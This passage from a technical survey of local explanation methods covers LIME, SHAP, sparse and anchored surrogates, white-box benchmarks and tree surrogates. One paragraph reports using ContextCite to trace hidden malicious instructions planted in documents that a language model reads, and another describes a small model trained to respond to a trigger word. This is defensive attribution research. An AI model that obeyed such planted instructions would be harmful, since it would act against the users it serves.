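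Some of the detected interactions are clearly real. On one puzzle dataset, allowing interactions noticeably improved on the additive model's predictions. On that dataset, iBreakDown found an interaction in every explanation of the forest and the deepest boosted trees, and in no explanation of the additive model. The benchmark is good evidence that strong local interactions are common in tree ensembles, but neither 71% nor 36% is a reliable estimate of how common. The benchmark also does not measure how much of the local variation these interactions account for.

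### Recent measurements

In newer studies, the importance of feature interactions varies widely between models. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) examines a neural network with four inputs that predicts how snow's reflectivity changes. It attributes less than 5% of the variance in the predictions to interactions between pairs of inputs. This figure is an average over all input values, so particular predictions could still depend on stronger interactions.

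*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) measures feature interactions near individual inputs and finds that they dominate single-feature effects in some regression tasks, including predicting house prices in Ames. This is hard to reconcile with the average R² of 0.87 that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos got from linear surrogates on the Ames data, though the two studies may have used different models and different neighborhoods around each input.

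Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data before trusting SHAP. If it matches the black box, interactions probably matter little. They say additive models, sometimes with pair terms, often do as well as any other model on tabular data but lag far behind on images, and they found a large gap in their own test on bird photographs. An additive model that imitates f's outputs is a better test than one that only matches its accuracy, because two equally accurate models can work differently.

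The most direct measurements of feature interactions come from inside language models. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features, recorded how the output changed, and fitted a linear surrogate to predict the change from the set of features removed. They scored the surrogate on new random subsets, so the variance it leaves unexplained is due to interactions between features, plus some fitting error.

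The median unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but it was often small (about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example). Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the share in eight of nine settings. Ma and colleagues got a quite different result when they added 16 published "steering" directions to another model's activity in various combinations and measured the effect on its answers to 1,400 exam questions. A linear surrogate left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pair terms reduced this to 39%, part of which is probably fitting error, because the 137 coefficients were fitted to only 512 combinations. These figures describe internal features, and a surrogate fitted to the words of a prompt could do better or worse.

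## What a short explanation costs in fidelity

The R² limits in the last section apply when the surrogate gives every feature a weight. An applicant whose form has forty entries would then receive forty weights. In practice people cut the list to a handful, which lowers fidelity even when f is exactly linear.

### How much people can take in

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting variables at once. They therefore aim for explanations with four or five features. Experiments with actual explanations are less conclusive about this limit.

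In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. The rules were presented as the output of a machine learning system. Correct answers took about one second longer for each extra line of rules, so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded anyone who failed the practice questions.

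The type of question mattered more than the number of lines in the explanation. In the experiments on length, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of changing one observation than to predict the system's recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant who wonders what to change is asking the harder kind of question.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. The two models made the same prediction for nearly every apartment. Some participants saw their model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions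 no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who did not. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the odd layout removed the difference.

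These results favor short explanations when people have to apply them quickly or predict the model's output, but they do not identify a best value of K. In both studies, the longer explanations were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so the bank cannot use the results to decide whether an applicant is better off with five weights and an R² of 0.6 or ten weights and an R² of 0.9.

### What each dropped feature costs

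The cost is easy to calculate when the features are independent. Suppose that f is a weighted sum of standardized features, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d·x_d

Each feature adds βⱼ² to the variance of f. The best surrogate with K features keeps the K largest coefficients as they are, which gives

R² = (sum of the K largest βⱼ²) / (sum of all βⱼ²)

| Coefficients of f | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
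|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Each half the one before | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Twenty equal ones | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A short explanation loses little fidelity if a few features dominate. If twenty features matter equally, five of them account for only a quarter of the variation, and reaching an R² of 0.9 takes eighteen. Changing the kernel or the number of perturbations does not help, because f is already linear and the surrogate has the right weights.

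Leaving features out of a surrogate reduces its fidelity, in addition to any loss from interactions. With equally likely masks, the surrogate for the refused applicant has an R² of 0.945 if it includes both debt and missed payments, but only 0.65 with missed payments alone. For an AND of five features, the R² falls from 0.16 with all five to 0.10 with three.

### Choosing among correlated features

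When features are correlated, dropping one can leave fidelity almost unchanged. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the two features have a correlation of 0.95. A surrogate that keeps only x₁ has an R² of 0.975, because x₁ largely predicts x₂. But its weight on x₁ is 1.95, nearly double the true coefficient, and the reader learns nothing about x₂. A surrogate that keeps only x₂ has the same R².

The original LIME paper uses the Lasso to choose features. The Lasso first picks the feature most correlated with f's outputs. When two features are nearly identical, small random differences in the sample determine which one it picks, so the explanation may name a different feature on the next run.

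The Lasso can also pick a feature that f ignores. Suppose the bank's model adds up income and savings, which are independent of each other, and does not use the applicant's credit limit. If the credit limit has a correlation of 0.6 with both, its correlation with f is 0.85, while income and savings each have a correlation of 0.71 with f. The credit limit therefore enters first. Income or savings enters next, and if LIME stops at two features and the second is income, refitting gives

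g = 0.94 × credit limit + 0.44 × income

with an R² of 0.78. Income and savings together would have an R² of 1. Forward selection, which adds the most helpful feature at each step, makes the same mistake here. A search over all pairs would find the right one, though with K = 1 even an exhaustive search would choose the credit limit.

This problem arises when the perturbations come from real records, and in text, where LIME's masks are correlated. LIME's sampler for tables avoids it by drawing each column independently, but this creates unrealistic applicants.

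### Losing agreement at the input

R² measures fit across the whole neighborhood, and a short explanation can fit considerably worse at x0. Let f = 3u₁ + 2u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅, where each u is +1 if the mask keeps a feature and −1 if it removes it. At x0, every u is +1 and f is 8. The best surrogate with two features, 3u₁ + 2u₂, has an R² of 0.81 but gives only 5 at x0, because the three omitted features each add 1 to f there.

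Likewise, in the caffeine example of Amparore and colleagues, the four largest SHAP values led to only 0.67, although the forest gave 0.72.

One can force the two-feature surrogate to give 8 at x0. With the masks equally likely, the best one that does so is

g = 1 + 4u₁ + 3u₂

This surrogate's R² is 0.63. It spreads the missing 3 over the intercept and the two weights, so it now overstates the effect of both features. Removing the first feature lowers f by 6 but g by 8. This surrogate suits an applicant who wants terms that add up to the prediction, but the original weights are better for showing the effect of a change.

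### Anchored explanations with at most K features

Koriche and colleagues require the surrogate both to match f at x0 and to have at most K non-zero weights, counting the intercept. Their features are yes-or-no statements such as "income is at least $65,000", coded as +1 or −1. In one of their examples, a bank offers a customer an interest rate of 8%. The explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8.

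They judge such an explanation by its relevance error. Take all the inputs that g cannot distinguish from x0, meaning that the weighted sum of their features is the same. The relevance error is the average loss from assuming that f gives these inputs the same output as x0:

R(g) = E[ ¼(f(z) − f(x0))² | g(z) = g(x0) ]

For a classifier with outputs of −1 and +1, the relevance error is the share of indistinguishable inputs that f puts in the other class. If an approved applicant's explanation lists only income and debt ratio, a relevance error of 0.02 means that f would refuse 2% of applicants who match on both.

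The fidelity error is more familiar. It is the usual mean squared error over the neighborhood, divided by 4:

F(g) = E[ ¼(f(z) − g(z))² ]

Koriche and colleagues also use the symbol σ, but theirs measures how concentrated the neighborhood is. A larger σ makes the neighborhood more local, whereas a larger kernel width in LIME makes it less local. Each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so on average half of the features change at σ = 0, about 27% at σ = 1, and about 12% at σ = 2. The kernel in the loan example, which halves the weight for each replaced feature, corresponds to σ = 0.69.

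#### Why relevance is hard to optimize

Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard if f is a neural network. There are about 75 million ways to choose five features out of a hundred. For each choice, computing the error exactly means counting how many of the 2⁹⁵ inputs that match x0 on those five features get a different output, which is itself a hard problem.

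The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to decide whether some of a logical formula's variables can be fixed so that most settings of the others make it true. Koriche and colleagues build a network for which a good explanation exists exactly when the answer is yes. A short explanation might break this equivalence by using variables that it is not supposed to fix. To prevent that, they replace each such variable with K + 1 new ones and make the network depend only on whether an odd or even number of them are on. Fixing K of the new variables then gives no information about whether that number is odd or even.

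The result concerns exact answers in the worst case. Estimating a given explanation's relevance error by sampling is much easier, because with K = 5 and σ = 1, at least a fifth of the perturbations match x0 on the chosen features.

#### From fidelity to relevance

Their way around the difficulty is to minimize the fidelity error instead, because for anchored explanations

R(g) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^K · F(g)

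The proof uses the perturbations that match x0 on all K features, which g cannot distinguish from x0. A perturbation matches in this way with probability at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−K). Because of anchoring, g equals f(x0) on all these inputs, so its squared error there is exactly the loss that R averages. These inputs contribute R times their probability to F, and the rest contribute at least zero.

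For K = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. At σ = 1, raising K to 10 increases the factor to 23. The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, since an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit badly elsewhere in the neighborhood.

Koriche and colleagues give two algorithms for minimizing the fidelity error on a sample. The exact one uses a binary variable to turn each feature on or off, with at most K on, and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which can prove that no better choice exists. The fast one, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and then moves to the nearest set of weights that is anchored and has at most K non-zero entries. At K = 5 and σ = 1, its error is guaranteed to be at most about 500 times the best possible, plus a small tolerance.

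#### Comparison with LIME and MAPLE

The experiments covered neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten predictions from each, K = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 perturbations. After conversion to yes-or-no statements, the datasets had between 12 and 1,652 features. The fast algorithm did far better than its guarantee. Its fidelity error matched the exact algorithm's to three decimal places on 12 datasets and was at most 6% higher on the other four. It took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. Within its two-minute limit, the solver proved its answer optimal in every case with up to 69 features, but in only 2 of the 60 cases with 149 or more.

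MAPLE, which fits a linear model to neighbors chosen by a random forest, does not limit the length of its explanations. They averaged 598 non-zero weights on the largest dataset, and MAPLE failed to match f(x0) in 84% of cases. LIME used only five weights but never matched f(x0) exactly. Its average gap from f(x0) ranged from 0.03 to 0.78 across datasets, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart.

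These are results for four of the classification datasets, measured on fresh perturbations:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Duplicate listings (Nomao) | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

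LIME had a higher average relevance error than the exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last. The median ratio of LIME's error to the exact method's was 1.3. Each average comes from only ten predictions, and the errors vary a lot. On the credit data, for example, the standard deviation of LIME's relevance error was 0.047, larger than the average.

The theoretical bound helps little at these settings. For the duplicate listings, 4.8 × 0.227 is more than 1, so the bound allows f to disagree on every matching input. For the credit data, it allows a relevance error of 0.51, but the measured error was 0.007.

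Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's worse relevance to its lack of anchoring, but that can only be an indirect cause, because adding a constant to LIME's intercept would make it match f at x0 without changing its relevance error. That error depends on which inputs g treats as identical to x0, and this set of inputs is almost always the same for two surrogates with the same features, whatever their weights. So if LIME's relevance is worse, it must have chosen different features. Anchoring may improve the choice because it favors features that together account for f(x0).

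K here is also the number of statements in an explanation, not the number of table columns. A numerical column becomes four statements, so an explanation with five statements might cover only two columns.

### When a simple approximation exists at all

All of these methods search for the best short explanation, but even the best one may be poor. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a simple approximation can be accurate at all. They approximate binary classifiers with decision trees and measure a tree's complexity by its depth. Each split must use a test from a fixed family of simple tests, such as which side of a line a point is on.

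"A Theory of Interpretable Approximations" proves that only three cases are possible when a decision tree approximates a classifier. In the first, no tree of any size can get arbitrarily close to the classifier on every distribution of inputs. In the second, a close enough tree always exists, but no limit on its depth, even one that grows with the required accuracy, works for every distribution. In the third, a single depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution. There is no intermediate case in which the necessary depth grows slowly and predictably with accuracy.

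A classifier that labels points by whether they fall inside a circle illustrates all three cases. If the tree can use only vertical lines, it cannot separate a point inside the circle from a point directly above it outside the circle. If it can use any line, it can approximate the circle as closely as desired, but it needs more lines the more tightly the inputs cluster around the edge. If no inputs fall within some fixed distance outside the edge, a single polygon drawn in that gap classifies every input correctly.

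The intermediate cases vanish because weak trees can be combined. If trees of some fixed depth can do slightly better than a coin toss, by the same margin on every distribution, then a majority vote among a fixed number of them can reach any accuracy, and one deeper tree can reproduce the vote.

Bressan and colleagues aim to explain a whole model, but their result holds for every distribution, so it also covers every neighborhood of every applicant. In the favorable case, the bank could explain all of its decisions with trees under a single depth limit. The theorem gives no method for finding these trees, and they could be far too deep for anyone to read. It also does not carry over to linear surrogates with K weights, which cannot match a circular boundary no matter how many features they keep.

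### Which sentences a language model used

Sparsity works well when f depends on only a few of its inputs near x0. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found this when they traced a language model's statements to the text it had been given. When a user asks a question about a long article, for example, ContextCite treats each sentence of the article as a feature, removes random subsets of sentences, and records how likely the model is to produce the same statement without them. It then uses the Lasso to fit a linear surrogate, whose weights show how much each sentence contributed. The size of the Lasso penalty, rather than a fixed K, determines how many weights are nonzero.

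The surrogate predicts the log-odds of the statement instead of its probability. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a linear function suits them better. In an example about Antarctic weather, two of 98 sentences mattered most. The log-odds fell into four clusters by which of the two were present, and removing both had roughly the sum of their separate effects. Only 32 random subsets, fewer than the number of sentences, were enough for the surrogate to capture this. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 weights from 32 outputs, but the Lasso can if nearly all of the weights are zero.

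To check whether this was typical, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted how many removals changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. Usually only a few did, even in long articles. The count may be too low, because removing a sentence changes little if another sentence gives the same fact. The Lasso surrogates also had lower errors on new random subsets than least squares when fitted to few subsets.

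They then compared ContextCite with attributions based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing single sentences. The tests used two language models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, whose texts averaged 32 to 166 sentences. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat every other method, both at finding sentences whose removal made the statement less likely and at ranking the effects of random removals. The ranking test does not measure the size of the effects, so the errors on new subsets are better evidence that the weights are accurate.

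The short lists were also useful for finding malicious instructions hidden in the text. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, though some of the test sets had only about twenty examples. In one apparent failure, a model refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation instead of the hidden instruction. That attribution was probably correct, because the model refused even without the hidden instruction.

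Later work has both extended the method and looked for alternatives that need less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same kind of surrogate to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and again needs fewer subsets than there are features. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead speeds up the removal of one source at a time, and reports a better balance of accuracy and computation than earlier methods, including ContextCite. It treats the effects of single removals as what ContextCite approximates, although those effects can miss a fact that the article states twice.

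## Tests on models whose structure is known

Cohen-Wang and colleagues could check ContextCite's weights only by removing sentences and recording the output, because nobody can directly see how a large language model uses an article. In other tests, researchers build or choose a simpler model f whose workings they already understand, explain it as if it were a black box, and compare the explanation with what they know.

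An explanation can differ from the expected answer because the surrogate fits f badly or because the two measure different quantities. For the parabola at x0 = 3, a test that uses the feature's total effect of 9 as the expected answer would mark the correct slope of 6 as an error.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, distinguish three sources of the expected answers used to test explanations, which are people's annotations, the way researchers generated the data, and the model itself. They prefer the model as the source, because a model trained on artificial data may not use the features that researchers planted in the data.

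### Finding the right words

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the 2016 LIME paper. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME then listed ten words for each of 400 test reviews. They measured recall, the percentage of the words used by the model that were also on LIME's list. Recall averaged over 90% for both models on both datasets.

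A rival method removed the most influential words one at a time. It did poorly on the trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing because the remaining words can support the same prediction. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words whose removal matters only when others are removed too.

Recall is a lenient score, however. If a tree used four words for a review, LIME could list ten, and the six wrong words did not lower the score. Recall also ignores the sign and size of the weights. In addition, the models took the presence or absence of words as input, which is the same information LIME's masks record. The result shows that LIME can find the relevant words in a sparse model, but not that its weights are accurate.

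### Adding up known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer also scored the size of each feature's contribution. Their models are sums of separate parts, each using one or a few features, such as

f = x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

The value of each part at x0 is its true contribution. LIME's estimate for a feature is the feature's weight times its value, after undoing the rescaling that LIME applies to the data. If a part uses two features, the MatchEffects algorithm groups the parts and estimates that overlap, then compares the sum of the true contributions with the sum of LIME's estimates. In this formula all four parts fall into one group, so the test can compare only the totals.

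They generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. LIME explained 39% of them and SHAP explained 91%. LIME typically failed because its perturbations left the range where a formula is defined, for instance by requiring the logarithm of a negative number. A forest or an ordinary neural network accepts any number, so this failure rate is weak evidence about LIME's usual applications. The failures also distort the average errors. Because LIME explained only the simpler of the large formulas, its error appeared to fall as the number of features grew. In general, errors grew with more features and more interactions.

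The next test used models trained on real data. These models were sums of either smooth curves or small neural networks. For the handwritten digits, the model was a small image network that also adds up separate parts. The errors are cosine distances, which are 0 if the estimated contributions are proportional to the true ones and 1 if the two vectors of contributions are at right angles.

| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
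|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home credit (FICO) | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home credit (FICO) | Networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's lead comes partly from the test's design. For a sum of single-feature parts, each SHAP value is the part's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back, which gives exactly the expected answer. LIME gets no such correction, and no number of queries to the model could replace it, because functions with the same outputs can have different parts. For example, (x₁ + 5) + (x₂ − 5) has the same outputs as x₁ + x₂, but its parts make different contributions. They do report that some explanations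 had the right shape but were shifted up or down.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that tabular LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their separate explanations. LIME's errors on an additive model must therefore come from the individual terms, either because those terms are nonlinear or because the test defines their contributions differently from LIME.

Some of the errors are clearly real. The network for Boston house prices used a feature calculated from the share of Black residents in each town. SHAP tracked that feature's contribution closely, but LIME recovered little more than the average contribution. Someone using LIME to check the network for racial bias could have missed how the feature affected predictions for different towns.

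Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods that best reproduced f's output gave the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation was 1.00 for the reoffending networks but only 0.20 for the credit curves. Each ranking covered at most five methods, so these figures are rough, but they show that a surrogate can reproduce the output well even when its individual contributions are wrong.

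*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) reached a different conclusion about LIME. It tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models, whose log-odds are exact sums of one term per feature. LIME was the most accurate method by cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, ahead of SHAP. By rank correlation, the best method was often a third one, which isn't designed to split the prediction into a sum. The top-ranked explainer therefore depended on the choice of score, even though the correct answer was known.

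### Recovering a linear model

If f is linear, a linear surrogate can copy it perfectly. Han and colleagues turn this into a condition they call model recovery. When f belongs to the family G from which the method chooses its surrogate, the method passes if it returns g = f for at least one setting of the kind of noise it uses.

When inputs are continuous, plain gradients and methods that add small amounts of noise return the coefficients of a linear model. Methods that use masks, including LIME and kernel SHAP, return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues confirmed this on 100 predictions of a linear regression for life expectancy, and found the same pattern for a logistic regression on credit data.

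If a linear model adds 0.01 to the risk of default for every $1,000 of debt, then for an applicant who owes $30,000, the gradient is 0.01 and LIME's weight is 0.30, provided a removed debt counts as zero. Both are right, and dividing LIME's weight by 30 gives the gradient. This conversion fails only when the feature's value is zero. LIME gives missed payments a weight of 0 for an applicant who has none, however heavily the model would penalize the first one. By Han and colleagues' condition, LIME fails here, even though its weights correctly measure the effect of removing each feature.

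In a different example, masking does lose information. Let f = sin(wx), and let the surrogate also be a sine curve with an unknown w. If w is π and x0 is 1, f is 0 whether the mask keeps the feature or sets it to zero. No number of perturbations can then reveal w, because masking never produces values between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues therefore recommend additive noise for continuous features and masks for features that are either present or absent.

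### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behavior. They compare explanations with answers they worked out by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. The table gives mean squared errors for some of these networks. The last column is for ordinary networks trained on the same data.

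| Behavior | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.253 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.104 |
| AND | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| OR | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.063 |

LIME is exact for the weighted sum but inaccurate once features interact. Comparing the two Shapley columns separates estimation error from differences in how the correct answer is defined. Both Shapley methods estimate the same values, yet kernel SHAP's error on AND is about 35 times as large as the other method's, so the definition can't explain the gap. Kernel SHAP probably used too few perturbations.

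The results for the trained networks are harder to interpret. The network with canceling features had a mean squared prediction error of 0.160, so it had not fully learned the intended rule. Part of LIME's 0.253 may reflect the network's mistakes.

Lee, Wong and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. Removing one word at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger, while LIME put only 37% there. They blame the model's non-linearity. But if the output depended only on whether one word was present, it would be linear in the mask, and LIME could match it exactly. LIME may have used too few perturbations, or the other words may affect the output once the trigger is gone.

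Earlier benchmarks also generated tabular problems with known answers. Guidotti's *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth* (2021) uses artificial classifiers, but Carmichael and Scheirer class its answers as inexact because they rely on a proxy such as the gradient. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) introduces XAI-Bench, which draws data from known distributions and can therefore measure the distance to the true Shapley values. This is a clean test of estimation if one accepts Shapley values as the right answer. OpenXAI (2022) derives its answers from the most accurate possible model, but Lee, Wong and colleagues point out that a trained model may not match it.

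### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, created images in which they know which pixels matter. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, against a noisy background. There are four tasks:

| Task | What separates the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
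| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied with the background |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, with the same sign or opposite signs |
| Moved and rotated | A T or an L in any position, turned by a multiple of 90° |

They trained a logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and kept only models with at least 80% accuracy. They then ran 16 explanation methods, mostly at default settings. One score is the share of total importance that an explanation assigns to the shapes. It does not penalize leaving out some of the shapes' pixels, since a model may need only a few of them.

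No method was best in every test. LIME often failed to produce sensible explanations for any of the three models. A linear fit cannot capture XOR, as already explained, but the log-odds of a logistic regression are exactly linear, so LIME's settings probably caused its failures on the logistic regression.

When the background was smooth noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly every explainer on the XOR and the moved-and-rotated tasks. An edge detector uses only the image, so it would give the same result for any model. A high score can therefore come from outlining a prominent shape, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the moved shapes stood out unusually clearly.

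### Features that only cancel noise

Most methods did worse on smooth backgrounds than on random ones. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, which have no relation to the outcome but help a model remove noise from other features. Neighboring pixels in a smooth background are similar, so a model can use those outside a shape to estimate and subtract the noise inside it.

Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from a scale reading, x₁, and the weight of their clothes, x₂. Even if clothing weight is unrelated to body weight, the right model is f = x₁ − x₂. A linear surrogate gives x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 1 and −1. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, so by their standard the coefficient on x₂ is a false positive.

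Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a correction called PatternLocal. It takes a surrogate's weights w and calculates how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across real data near x0:

a = Cov(x, w·x) / Var(w·x)

In the example, w·x is body weight. If all the data points count equally, the scale reading gets a score of 1 and the clothes get 0. For the XAI-TRIS images, every method was tuned to the known answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal then clearly beat LIME and the other explainers on the XOR and moved-and-rotated tasks, but edge detectors matched or beat it for moved shapes on smooth backgrounds.

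The correction works less well as the kernel narrows. Gjølbye and colleagues' derivation assumes that giving nearby data more weight leaves the covariances unchanged, which is true only for a wide kernel. If body weight and clothes are normally distributed with a variance of 1, a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1 assigns 0.67 to the scale reading and −0.33 to the clothes. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the values are 0.50 and −0.50, so the suppressor counts as much as it would without the correction.

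Adding a kilogram to the entry for clothes lowers f by a kilogram, so an explanation that gives clothes a coefficient of 0 would miss this effect. PatternLocal is useful for finding which measurements carry information about body weight, but for local fidelity the original coefficients are correct. LIME may score lower on smooth backgrounds partly because it accurately explains models that do use the background.

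### Errors of the model and errors of the explainer

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a related ambiguity in all tests that take their correct answers from data. If an explanation misses a planted feature, the explainer may have failed, or the model may never have used that feature.

In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) try to tell these apart by scoring LIME against both answers. They generated data with three informative features and seven redundant ones, made by mixing the first three and adding noise. They trained a random forest, ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs, and counted how often its top three features were exactly the expected ones. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which this count raises the odds from a starting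 value of 1 to 7. If half the runs agree, the odds rise to 1 to 1, a factor of 7, so the score is log 7, or about 1.9.

When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME agreed much better with the forest's ranking than with the three informative features. The forest was relying on the redundant copies, so a test based on the data alone would have wrongly counted that reliance as an error in LIME. When noise made up 70% or more of the mixture, the forest had to use the informative features, and the two agreement scores converged.

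Between 50% and 70%, LIME matched the data better than it matched the forest. At 65%, narrowing LIME's kernel brought the two scores closer. Conti and colleagues suggest that the forest's output bends sharply near the inputs and that LIME's default neighborhood is too wide to capture this. The gap may also arise because a forest's ranking usually describes its predictions as a whole, and that ranking may not be correct for a single input.

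Even when f is fully known, the right local weights depend on the size of the neighborhood. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME has difficulty finding the locally important variables of a model made of separate pieces. Suppose f equals x₁ when x₃ is positive and x₂ otherwise, and x0 has x₃ = 0.5 and equal values of x₁ and x₂. Under normal perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best linear fit gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. With a standard deviation of 1, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, because f equals x₂ for 31% of the perturbations. A tester who expects a weight of 0 for x₂ has therefore chosen the smaller neighborhood. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no linear surrogate suits every neighborhood of such a model.

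### What a pass or a failure establishes

Passing a test on a simple model is weak evidence that an explanation method will work on a complicated one. LIME had no error on the hand-built weighted sum, but that network has none of the curvature or interactions that make linear surrogates fail. Lee, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that results on their networks may not apply to real ones.

A failure on a linear model is more informative, because a perfect linear surrogate exists. The complexity of f cannot explain the failure, so the cause must be the sampling, the settings, the software or the expected answer. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that does badly on additive models should not be expected to do well on typical neural networks, which have more interactions. Whether that follows depends on why the method failed. Perturbations that make a logarithm undefined are harmless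 to a neural network, but a shortage of perturbations is likely to get worse as the number of features grows.

Of the problems found in these tests, software faults carry over most directly to other networks. On a hand-built network where some inputs have no effect on the predicted class, DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions back through a network, had an error of 62.9 when it should have had almost none. Lee, Wong and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library that applied a normalization step at the wrong point. With the step in the right place, the error was zero. The same fault could affect anyone who used that version of Captum to explain class probabilities, however large their network.

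## Trees, splines and other surrogates that can bend

LIME's minimization works with any family of surrogates, so when no line fits f near the applicant, one can fit a more flexible surrogate to the same perturbations. Researchers have tried trees, curves, splines and sets of several lines. Each can follow some shapes that a line cannot, and each gives the applicant a different kind of explanation.

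### Regression trees

A regression tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one number for every input that ends up in the same group, or leaf. Fitted to the four rows of the loan example, a tree with three leaves looks like this:

| Leaf | Tree | f |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, high debt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Missed payments, typical debt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No missed payments | 0.36 | 0.40 or 0.28, depending on debt |

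The tree has three numbers, as the linear surrogate does, and a slightly higher R² (0.97 against 0.96). It captures part of the interaction that the linear surrogate averaged out, since it gives the exact effect of debt for someone with missed payments. But it shows no effect of debt for anyone else, although f also depends on debt for them.

LIMEtree, which Sokol and Flach (2025) describe in *LIMETREE*, fits trees like this to LIME's masks. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, and the results can be hard to reconcile. LIMEtree fits a single tree for all the classes under study, and each leaf holds the probability of every class. It adds splits until the weighted squared error falls below a level that the user sets.

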